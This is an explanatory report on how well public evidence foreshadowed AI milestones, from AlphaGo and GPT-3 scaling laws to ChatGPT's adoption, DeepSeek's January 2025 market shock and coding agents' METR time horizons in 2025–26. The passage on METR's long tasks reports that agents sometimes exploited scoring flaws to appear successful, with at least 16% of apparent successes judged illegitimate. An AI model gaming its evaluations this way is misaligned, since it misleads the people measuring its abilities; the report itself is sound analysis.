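- December 2014: Two teams posted papers on neural networks that played Go fairly well without any search.
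- January 2016: Google's AI laboratory DeepMind revealed in the journal Nature that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a private match the previous October.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

Coulom's ten years was a common estimate. DeepMind's own paper described beating a professional as something people had thought at least a decade away.

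In December 2014, two teams published work on networks trained to predict the next move in Go games between strong human players. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, used eight layers and about 15 million positions. Their networks won 85% to 91% of games against GNU Go, a traditional program, and 12% to 14% against Fuego, a much stronger one that used tree search. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a twelve-layer network trained on 27 million positions. Two of the four researchers worked at Google DeepMind and a third at Google Brain, another Google AI group. The network chose the expert's move 55% of the time, about as often as a strong amateur did, and won 97% of its games against GNU Go. It won only 11% against Pachi, another tree-search program, when Pachi simulated 100,000 games per move.

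Maddison and colleagues also varied the size of the network. A "filter" here is one of the pattern detectors in a layer.

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

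These results gave a careful reader good reason to shorten a ten-year estimate. Researchers had tried neural networks on Go since the 1990s with modest success. GNU Go had consistently beaten earlier programs that only predicted moves, and one team had concluded in 2003 that such a predictor could not play a strong game by itself. Scepticism about neural networks was therefore reasonable until December 2014, when two teams independently published results that contradicted it. Larger networks were still doing better, and Clark and Storkey had limited the size of theirs so that training took only four days on a single graphics card, far less hardware than Google could use.

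Both papers also pointed to combining a network with tree search as the next step. Maddison and colleagues observed that their network sometimes misjudged whether large groups of stones would survive, a kind of whole-board question that tree search handles well. Their first program combining the two beat the network alone in 87% of games.

They published no games between the combined program and its strongest rivals, but their other results allow a rough estimate. The combined program beat the network at odds of about 6.5 to 1, and Pachi beat the same network at about 8 to 1. If odds multiply, as the Elo rating system for chess assumes, the combined program would have won about 45% of games against Pachi. A first attempt with very simple playouts had roughly equalled the best amateur-level programs, which was impressive but not evidence of professional strength. The papers also could not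 show what would happen once a network stopped imitating people. DeepMind later improved AlphaGo by having it play against itself, and added a second network to estimate who was winning.

Published research partly foreshadowed AlphaGo's success. The 2014 papers justified an estimate well below ten years, but hardly one as short as fifteen months. Both teams expected much stronger programs, though neither predicted when they would arrive.

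AlphaGo's five games against Fan Hui were the decisive evidence, and they were known only inside DeepMind from October 2015 to January 2016. After that, anyone could replay them. Lee Sedol still predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He had some reason to, because Fan Hui was a much weaker professional and AlphaGo's play in those games did not look world-class. But the games were five months old by the time of Lee's match, and AlphaGo had kept improving. Lee's way of judging an opponent would have worked well against a human professional, whose strength changes little in five months.

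### What scaling laws predicted about GPT-3

GPT-3 had a different kind of forerunner, a formula called a *scaling law*. It relates a neural network's error to the resources that went into the network, such as the amount of training data or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). For a language model, researchers measure error as *loss*. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next, usually calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

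In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured such curves using about fifty years of graphics processor time. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, they trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data, and error fell as a power of the amount of data. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. The researchers concluded that more data and larger models would predictably improve accuracy in many real applications.

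Their result could also discourage a reader, because the steady progress it predicted looked very expensive. For models that predict words, the exponent was about −0.066, so halving the loss would take more than 30,000 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues themselves remarked that language models would need far more data to improve significantly.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published similar laws for the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. They worked mostly at OpenAI, and their paper appeared in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. For a model with N parameters and ample training data, they found:

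L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a reduction of 5%. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and about 1.60 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion, a reduction of 30%. A loss of 2.30 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 10%, and a loss of 1.60 means 20%. The formula assumes that training continues until the model stops improving, which GPT-3's did not, so this calculation shows only the rough size of the effect.

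Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI then trained eight models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and reported the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The related law, which predicts loss from computing power, held over another hundredfold increase in computing power, with at most a slight departure from the curve. The trend therefore foreshadowed GPT-3's loss, and OpenAI had relied on the trend enough to pay for the model.

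Nobody could predict GPT-3's abilities from the same loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in capability, just as steady economic growth does not show which technologies are behind it. Brown and colleagues tested their models on adding pairs of three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8% of the time, and GPT-3 80% of the time. Memorization explains little of this, since only 17 of the 2,000 sums appeared in the training data. Readers could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

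Some researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. Shortly before GPT-3 appeared, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling model size had brought only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They wrote that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". But under a scaling law, one doubling should bring only a small gain. GPT-3 was ten times the size of the previous record holder, and it raised the best score from 68% to 76%, or to 86% when the prompt included worked examples.

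Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, made a similar mistake. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and they suspected that its basic design was the cause. Two years later Google's PaLM, which has much the same design and three times as many parameters, scored above chance. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* to illustrate how hard it is to tell whether a failure is permanent or the model is too small.

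### Were the sudden abilities real?

If abilities like three-digit addition really appear suddenly as models grow, testing small models gives no warning of what larger ones will do. If they only seem to appear suddenly, better measurements could provide that warning.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's loss can improve smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly, because any single task is a tiny part of everything a model does. They compared this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day. Wei and colleagues then defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. The size at which an ability appeared also differed between families of models, so the threshold for one family could not be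 applied to another. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has k tokens. If the scorer gives credit only when every token is right, and errors are independent, then:

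accuracy ≈ p^k

If we treat each of GPT-3's answers to three-digit sums as three independent digits, an accuracy of 1% on whole answers corresponds to getting 22% of digits right, 8% to 43%, and 80% to 93%. The apparent leap from almost nothing is a fairly steady climb when measured by digit.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by rescoring the same model answers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, they also found that the small models' accuracy had never been zero. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in ordinary image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

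Scoring explains much of the effect, but later work found jumps that it does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two sets of multiple-choice exams with measures that give partial credit. Performance still rose only after the training loss fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found another source of jumps in small models that learned addition. Models of the same size became either good or bad at longer sums, depending on the random numbers used to start their training. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise by chance.

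Forecasters can't count on task scores to follow a predictable curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). Some of the others got worse with scale, some showed no trend and some jumped. One test of common sense improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in another that used slightly different settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes more success in predicting abilities from a model's loss, as long as the training data stay the same, which they rarely do from one company's model to the next. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still don't know which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in how a model works internally.

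Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, an outsider in 2020 could have predicted less than their argument suggests. The outsider would have had to think of the task in advance and test several smaller models on it, using a score sensitive to small improvements. People who use a model for sums also need the whole answer to be right, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to them. GPT-3's abilities were partly foreshadowed, because the scaling papers made it likely that a much larger model would do many new things, but the papers didn't show which ones.

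### ChatGPT

By November 2022 the abilities themselves were no longer new. OpenAI had been offering models like the one behind ChatGPT to software developers for some time:

- June 2020: OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3.
- November 2021: It dropped the waiting list in the countries it served.
- January 2022: It made versions that it had trained to follow instructions the default.
- Spring 2022: It began selling a model from the GPT-3.5 series, from which it later made ChatGPT.
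- 30 November 2022: It put ChatGPT on a website where anyone could use it for free.

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023. OpenAI's staff had expected far fewer. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic a year later that the company had presented ChatGPT internally as a low-key research preview, and that some employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. John Schulman, who helped lead the work, told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that he had expected people to find ChatGPT intuitive but had not expected it to become so popular.

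Their low guesses were reasonable given what had happened to similar products. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 that August to little enthusiasm. In November it took down Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of criticism over false answers. The public could already use GPT-3 through the fantasy game AI Dungeon, where players found that they could steer it to any topic, as Ganguli and colleagues describe. None of these had attracted anything like ChatGPT's audience. ChatGPT's adoption was not foreshadowed, because even the people with the best information thought it unlikely.

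Google was surprised in a different way. It already had comparable technology, but it misjudged how many people would want such a system despite its errors, and how soon a rival would offer them one. It had shown LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, and had published results from PaLM in April 2022. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat ChatGPT posed to its search business. When employees asked that month whether the company had missed an opportunity, Jeff Dean, its head of AI, answered that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented one for its search engine Bing. Bard made a factual error in an advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

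A new interface can have this effect because people with access to a model may not know how to use it. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so users often got good answers only if they first wrote several examples of the task. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 had to recover words with stray punctuation between the letters. It succeeded 67% of the time after seeing examples and 8% of the time with only an instruction. Someone who tried it without examples would reasonably have concluded that it couldn't do the task. OpenAI trained the later models to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so users had much less need to know how to write prompts with examples.

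The number of people trying a model also matters because, as Ganguli and colleagues point out, an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to enter the right request. Suppose one user in 10,000 finds something remarkable enough to share widely in the first week. A thousand developers would probably find nothing like that, but a million public users would find about a hundred examples.

Many AI specialists were also surprised by what ChatGPT could do, although they could have paid to try a similar model months earlier. Researchers surveyed the summer before its release had expected several of its abilities to be years away. Planned Obsolescence quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, who told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he "and many others" had been surprised by the giant leap. Many academics privately told Cotra, who was then funding AI research, much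 the same. Several had used the free version of ChatGPT and were surprised again by how well its successor, GPT-4, could program and reason.

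## Was DeepSeek's advance visible before markets reacted in January 2025?

Like the technology behind ChatGPT, the DeepSeek models that alarmed investors in January 2025 had been public for some time. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer had set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. On 27 January, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, lost 17% of its market value, or $593 billion. According to Reuters reporting in StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*, this was more than double the previous record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street.

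### What DeepSeek had published

- 6 May 2024: DeepSeek released V2, a language model whose parameters anyone could download. It charged 2 yuan per million tokens of output, while the search company Baidu charged 120 for one of its models.
- 11–21 May 2024: Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Alibaba cut their prices, Alibaba by as much as 97%. Four hours after Alibaba's announcement, Baidu made two of its models free.
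- 20 November 2024: DeepSeek opened a preview of R1-Lite, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and promised to release such a model for download.
- 26 December 2024: It published V3, a much larger general model, with a technical report that stated the cost of training.
- 20 January 2025: It released R1, a full reasoning model built on V3.
- 27 January 2025: DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and Nvidia's shares fell.

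DeepSeek had also published the technical explanation for its low prices. Its models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Google had used the same idea in 2020, and DeepSeek had described its own version in January 2024. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, concluded that V3's design was not a surprise, though they admitted to having "20/20 hindsight".

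R1 was also less sudden than it seemed. DeepSeek (2024) had announced in November that its preview of R1 matched o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, on mathematics tests. OpenAI had released o1-preview only ten weeks before. To make R1, DeepSeek set V3 large numbers of mathematics and programming problems and rewarded correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 papers of a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 39.2% for V3 and 79.2% for o1. R1 was much weaker than o1 at recalling obscure facts (30% against 47%).

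### Who had noticed

Several specialists had singled out DeepSeek by the middle of 2024. The chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought DeepSeek's V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected Chinese models to become as formidable as Chinese drones and electric cars. A Chinese business publication quoted both that July in an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Later in the year, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated the interview into English and called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". It also cited an estimate that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced Hopper chips, which already made it doubtful that DeepSeek was a tiny company with hardly any hardware.

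Some of this reached the financial press. In Institutional Investor, Angelo Calvello quotes a mid-2024 Bloomberg column about a DeepSeek programming model that had impressed much of the technical community. The column mentioned the developers' claim to have beaten competitors at a fraction of the cost, despite US chip restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek's newest model surpasses OpenAI's o1 in 'reasoning' tasks* (2024) covered the R1 preview on the day it appeared.

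None of these people gave a date or a probability, so there is no forecast to score. But their reasons have held up well. They praised the efficiency of DeepSeek's designs, and that efficiency later made V3 cheap.

People had some reason to ignore them. Baidu's answer to ChatGPT had disappointed even Chinese users in 2023, and Fortune (2024) reported during the price war that China had more than 200 large language models by May 2024. Most of these turned out to matter little to American companies. The useful signal was that DeepSeek let outsiders download and test its models.

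### What the $5.6 million paid for

The V3 report contains a simple sum:

2.788 million GPU hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip that trains most AI models. The $2 is an assumed rental price for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia slowed down so it could sell the chip in China. The total hours are consistent with other numbers in the report. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU hours for each trillion tokens of text, so the main stage of training, which used 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million GPU hours. Later stages took the other 124,000. On a cluster of 2,048 chips, the main stage would have lasted about 54 days.

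The total is also plausible for a model of this kind. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to V3 and got about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported number. DeepSeek had trained efficiently, but its result was consistent with the trends that other companies relied on.

The sum covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek stated in the report that it had left out earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article written before R1 came out, estimated that the experiments took two to four times as much computing as the final run. At the same hourly price, that adds $11 million to $22 million. The article put the cost of running DeepSeek for a year, including chips, electricity and a technical team with 139 named authors, closer to $500 million.

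The sum also leaves out the cost of turning V3 into R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek did not publish that cost until September 2025, when it reported 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000. If DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI suggested two days after the crash, it also benefited from research that others had paid for.

DeepSeek's advantage therefore looks very different depending on what one compares:

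| Comparison | DeepSeek | American company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run with final training run | 2.8 million GPU hours (V3) | 30.8 million GPU hours (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) | 11 |
| A year's spending with a year's spending | About $500 million | About $10 billion | 20 |
| Final training run with a year's spending | $5.6 million | About $10 billion | 1,800 |

The yearly figures are rough estimates from Interconnects. An elevenfold saving on a model at least as good as Meta's was a real achievement. The ratio of 1,800 is meaningless, but many people made a similar comparison in January, when they set DeepSeek's training cost against American companies' budgets for chips and data centres. Charles Mok argued in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that this comparison was neither fair nor direct.

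### What investors concluded from it

Share prices that Monday suggest that investors were mainly worried about demand for hardware. Broadcom, another chip designer, fell 17.4%, and the electricity producer Vistra fell 28.3%. Microsoft and Google's parent company, both large buyers of chips and electricity, fell only 2.1% and 4.2%. Fear that America had lost its lead in AI would not explain why Vistra fell so much more than Microsoft. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's methods could reduce demand for chips, power and large data centres.

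That conclusion depends on how customers respond to lower costs. If each task needs a tenth of the computing, total demand for computing falls only when people run fewer than ten times as many tasks. Mok noted that some market analysts expected demand to rise, because using a resource more efficiently often increases total consumption of it.

Investors' misreading of the training figure explains much of the fall, but probably not all of it. DeepSeek also said that R1 cost 20 to 50 times less to use than o1, so even investors who understood the training figure could have wondered how long American companies could keep charging so much more. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most exposed to that risk, had no publicly traded shares to sell.

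Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, recovering a little over two-fifths of the loss. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager whose firm owned almost a million Nvidia shares, had already called the fall an overreaction. He thought DeepSeek's model was for phones and personal computers and so did not compete for data-centre chips. He was wrong about the model, which has 671 billion parameters and needs a data centre to run.

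### Why the news took a month to arrive

In a blog post of 26 December, *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, Simon Willison called the training cost "by far the most interesting detail" of the V3 report. Investors therefore had a month to react, but AI shares rallied on 22 January, two days after the release of R1, when President Trump announced a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure.

Calvello blames the assumptions that America's lead was secure, that rivals could not compete without billions of dollars, and that export controls would hold China back. The first was common even among people who followed the subject. A former guest on ChinaTalk's podcast had said in October 2023 that China would lag for a while. Commenting later on the Liang interview, the same person said it was worth examining why that had seemed right. Liang thought V2's innovations were fairly ordinary by American standards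 and believed they surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had made them.

People trusted the export controls partly because they were mistaken about timing. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* points out that DeepSeek obtained its H800s before the United States restricted them in October 2023. The relevant controls had not yet had time to work, so V3 is poor evidence that they had failed. Liang had told his interviewer that money was not DeepSeek's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

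The language barrier is a weaker explanation. Few American investors read Chinese business news, and Liang's interview took months to appear in English. But DeepSeek wrote its technical papers in English, and KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* reported in English in May 2024 that V2 had set off the price war. Reading more Chinese sources might not have helped much either. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *DeepSeek* (2025) that even China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024.

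The timing fits best with a fourth explanation, that people outside the field pay attention to products rather than papers. V3 came out the day after Christmas, with a report that only specialists were likely to read. Anyone could understand a free app beating ChatGPT in the download charts. On the day of R1's release, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported that its own model scored 77.5% on the same mathematics contest. That was almost as good as R1's result but caused no comparable alarm. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025) reports that people at the World Economic Forum in Davos had been talking about DeepSeek for days before interest surged over the final weekend.

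Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek* argued that the shock was more about economics than capability. AI companies already assumed that costs would fall steeply and that makers of open models would copy their advances, so on this view investors were catching up with what the industry knew. The article cited Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's estimate that the price of GPT-4-level AI had dropped a thousandfold in 18 months.

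DeepSeek surprised experts as well as the market. Interconnects, whose author builds language models for a living, wrote that DeepSeek had come much further than many experts predicted. Even so, public evidence foreshadowed the advance. By the end of December, outsiders could test DeepSeek's reasoning preview, download V3 and read its promise of an open reasoning model. That information barely moved share prices for weeks, so the crash itself was not foreshadowed.

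### The Huawei phone of 2023

Chinese hardware had already surprised American officials in a similar way. In August 2023 Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, had made the phone's main processor with a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing, and American controls introduced in October 2022 aimed to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres. Raimondo told Congress that she was upset by the news but had no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

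TechInsights had reported in July 2022 that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a bitcoin-mining machine. Huawei's phone processor came from a more advanced version of that process. But mining chips are small and repetitive, so a factory can make them profitably even with a defect rate that would ruin too many complicated phone processors. The 2022 report partly foreshadowed the Huawei chip, since it showed that SMIC had the technology, but not that SMIC could supply a popular phone a year later.

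Officials had less evidence about SMIC than investors had about DeepSeek, because anyone could measure how well V3 worked but only people inside SMIC could count its faulty chips.

### Was the alarm proportionate?

The fear about chips proved wrong. Nvidia's sales rose to $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025, from $35 billion a year earlier. Cheap Chinese models didn't stop American AI companies from growing either. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose far faster in 2025 than the forecasters in AI Digest's survey had expected.

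Later events gave more support to the concern about competition. In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which ITPro's *DeepSeek rocked Silicon Valley in January 2025* describes as equivalent to GPT-5, a model OpenAI had released four months earlier. By the time DeepSeek's V4 appeared in April 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot and others had also released strong open models that year, though Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to advance the frontier further. DeepSeek was by then trying to raise outside money, reportedly to stop richer rivals from hiring away its researchers. In May it made a 75% discount on its main model permanent, leaving the model's price at less than a tenth of OpenAI's, according to Semafor.

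Some American companies have adopted Chinese models. Soon after the crash, Mok reported that Microsoft had added R1 to its cloud service and that the AI search company Perplexity was running DeepSeek's models on servers in the United States and Europe. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which he called fast and cheap.

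## Why did coding agents outrun forecasts in 2025 and 2026?

Investors missed DeepSeek partly because few of them read technical papers, but coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision, surprised even people who read such papers for a living. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent programmer who helped found OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying some newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

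Rob Wiblin quotes both remarks in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, and admits to a similar embarrassment. Earlier that year he had released an episode on why experts thought AGI was further off than they had believed a year before, but by the time it came out, opinion had shifted back toward earlier dates.

### What people felt and what the measurements showed

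In autumn 2025, most people who tried agents found them too unreliable for real work. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August, and much of the public regarded it as a flop. Within the industry, interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spread the view that AI could not take over whole jobs without a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, and over December tens of thousands of programmers reported that they could leave it working alone on substantial projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the missing advances; companies had trained their models with more data and computing power, and the models had improved.

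Public measurements had shown no slowdown. The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a given chance of success.

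| Model | When METR published its result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

GPT-5's horizon was only a quarter longer than the previous best. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had already delivered most of the improvement in small steps.

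That same month, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Extrapolating from GPT-5's result at 135 days per doubling gives a best horizon of about four hours by late November, and Opus 4.5's was slightly longer.

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, drew a cautious conclusion from these numbers. He had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs would produce an eight-hour horizon by August, but they hadn't. Others were more sceptical. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, up from 20. When tdo (2025) posted the figure on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter called it strong evidence against the AI 2027 scenario, whose curve reached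 four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right about that curve, since the best 80% horizon was only an hour and a half the following April. But the commenter also guessed that GPT-5 would be the biggest release of 2025.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, showed a similar trend. According to Wiblin, it had risen two to three times faster since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024 than in the two years before. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration, but even in the most pessimistic, AI was improving as fast in late 2025 as ever.

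### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report had predicted AGI too late, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, at just under five hours.

If a horizon starts at h hours and doubles every d months, then after m months it is:

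h × 2^(m/d)

The table applies this to the horizon Cotra knew about in January and to the one METR measured a month later.

| Doubling time | From 5 hours, a year later | From 12 hours, ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the long-run trend) | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 5.3 months (implied by Cotra's median) | 24 hours | 44 hours |
| 4 months (the recent trend) | 40 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra knew that progress might have sped up, but she found the evidence ambiguous and chose a forecast between the older trend and the faster recent one. Another year of the recent trend would have reached the top of her range, so she gave only about a 20% chance that progress would be at least as fast as in the previous year.

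Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then reduced this to 12 in March after finding a statistical mistake. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecast already looked much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, since even the slow trend now implied a horizon of 32 hours by then. Her new guess was over 100 hours, which would require a doubling every 3.3 months.

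Cotra had other reasons besides the new measurement. Agents had built a web browser and a compiler (which translates code into processor instructions), projects that would take a person weeks or months, though both had unusually precise specifications. She also suspected that very long tasks are less difficult than their length suggests, because a month-long project can be divided among several workers in a way that fixing one small bug can't. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

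METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported results on longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of what she expected in March, with about six weeks of the year left. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks, but continuing the four-month trend from January would have come closer than either of her forecasts.

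### Running out of hard tasks

Opus 4.6's confidence interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that the model could not do. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. The original set had mostly tasks of eight hours or less. METR (2026) enlarged it in January 2026, but only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few failures left, a different result on two or three tasks could move the estimate by many hours.

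New tasks of this length are slow and expensive to make, since METR has to find professionals willing to spend days on each one. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its page also listed several leading models without a horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For much of 2026, therefore, the most closely watched public measure of AI progress provided little information about the best models.

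Agents also sometimes appeared to succeed by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate for this reason.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The trend could still be distorted if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, which can't be tested with the published data.

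### What the experts expected

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the stricter 80% horizon. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a much larger Anthropic model.

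Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is one doubling every seven months. So the experts' median matched the long-run trend, which had been out of date for more than a year. The trend of doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours.

The panel's longer-range forecasts implied even slower progress. The median expert thought the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. Even at seven months per doubling, it would do so in the autumn of 2027. The panel therefore expected progress to slow well below its historical rate, although nothing in METR's data suggested a slowdown.

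### A trial with the opposite result

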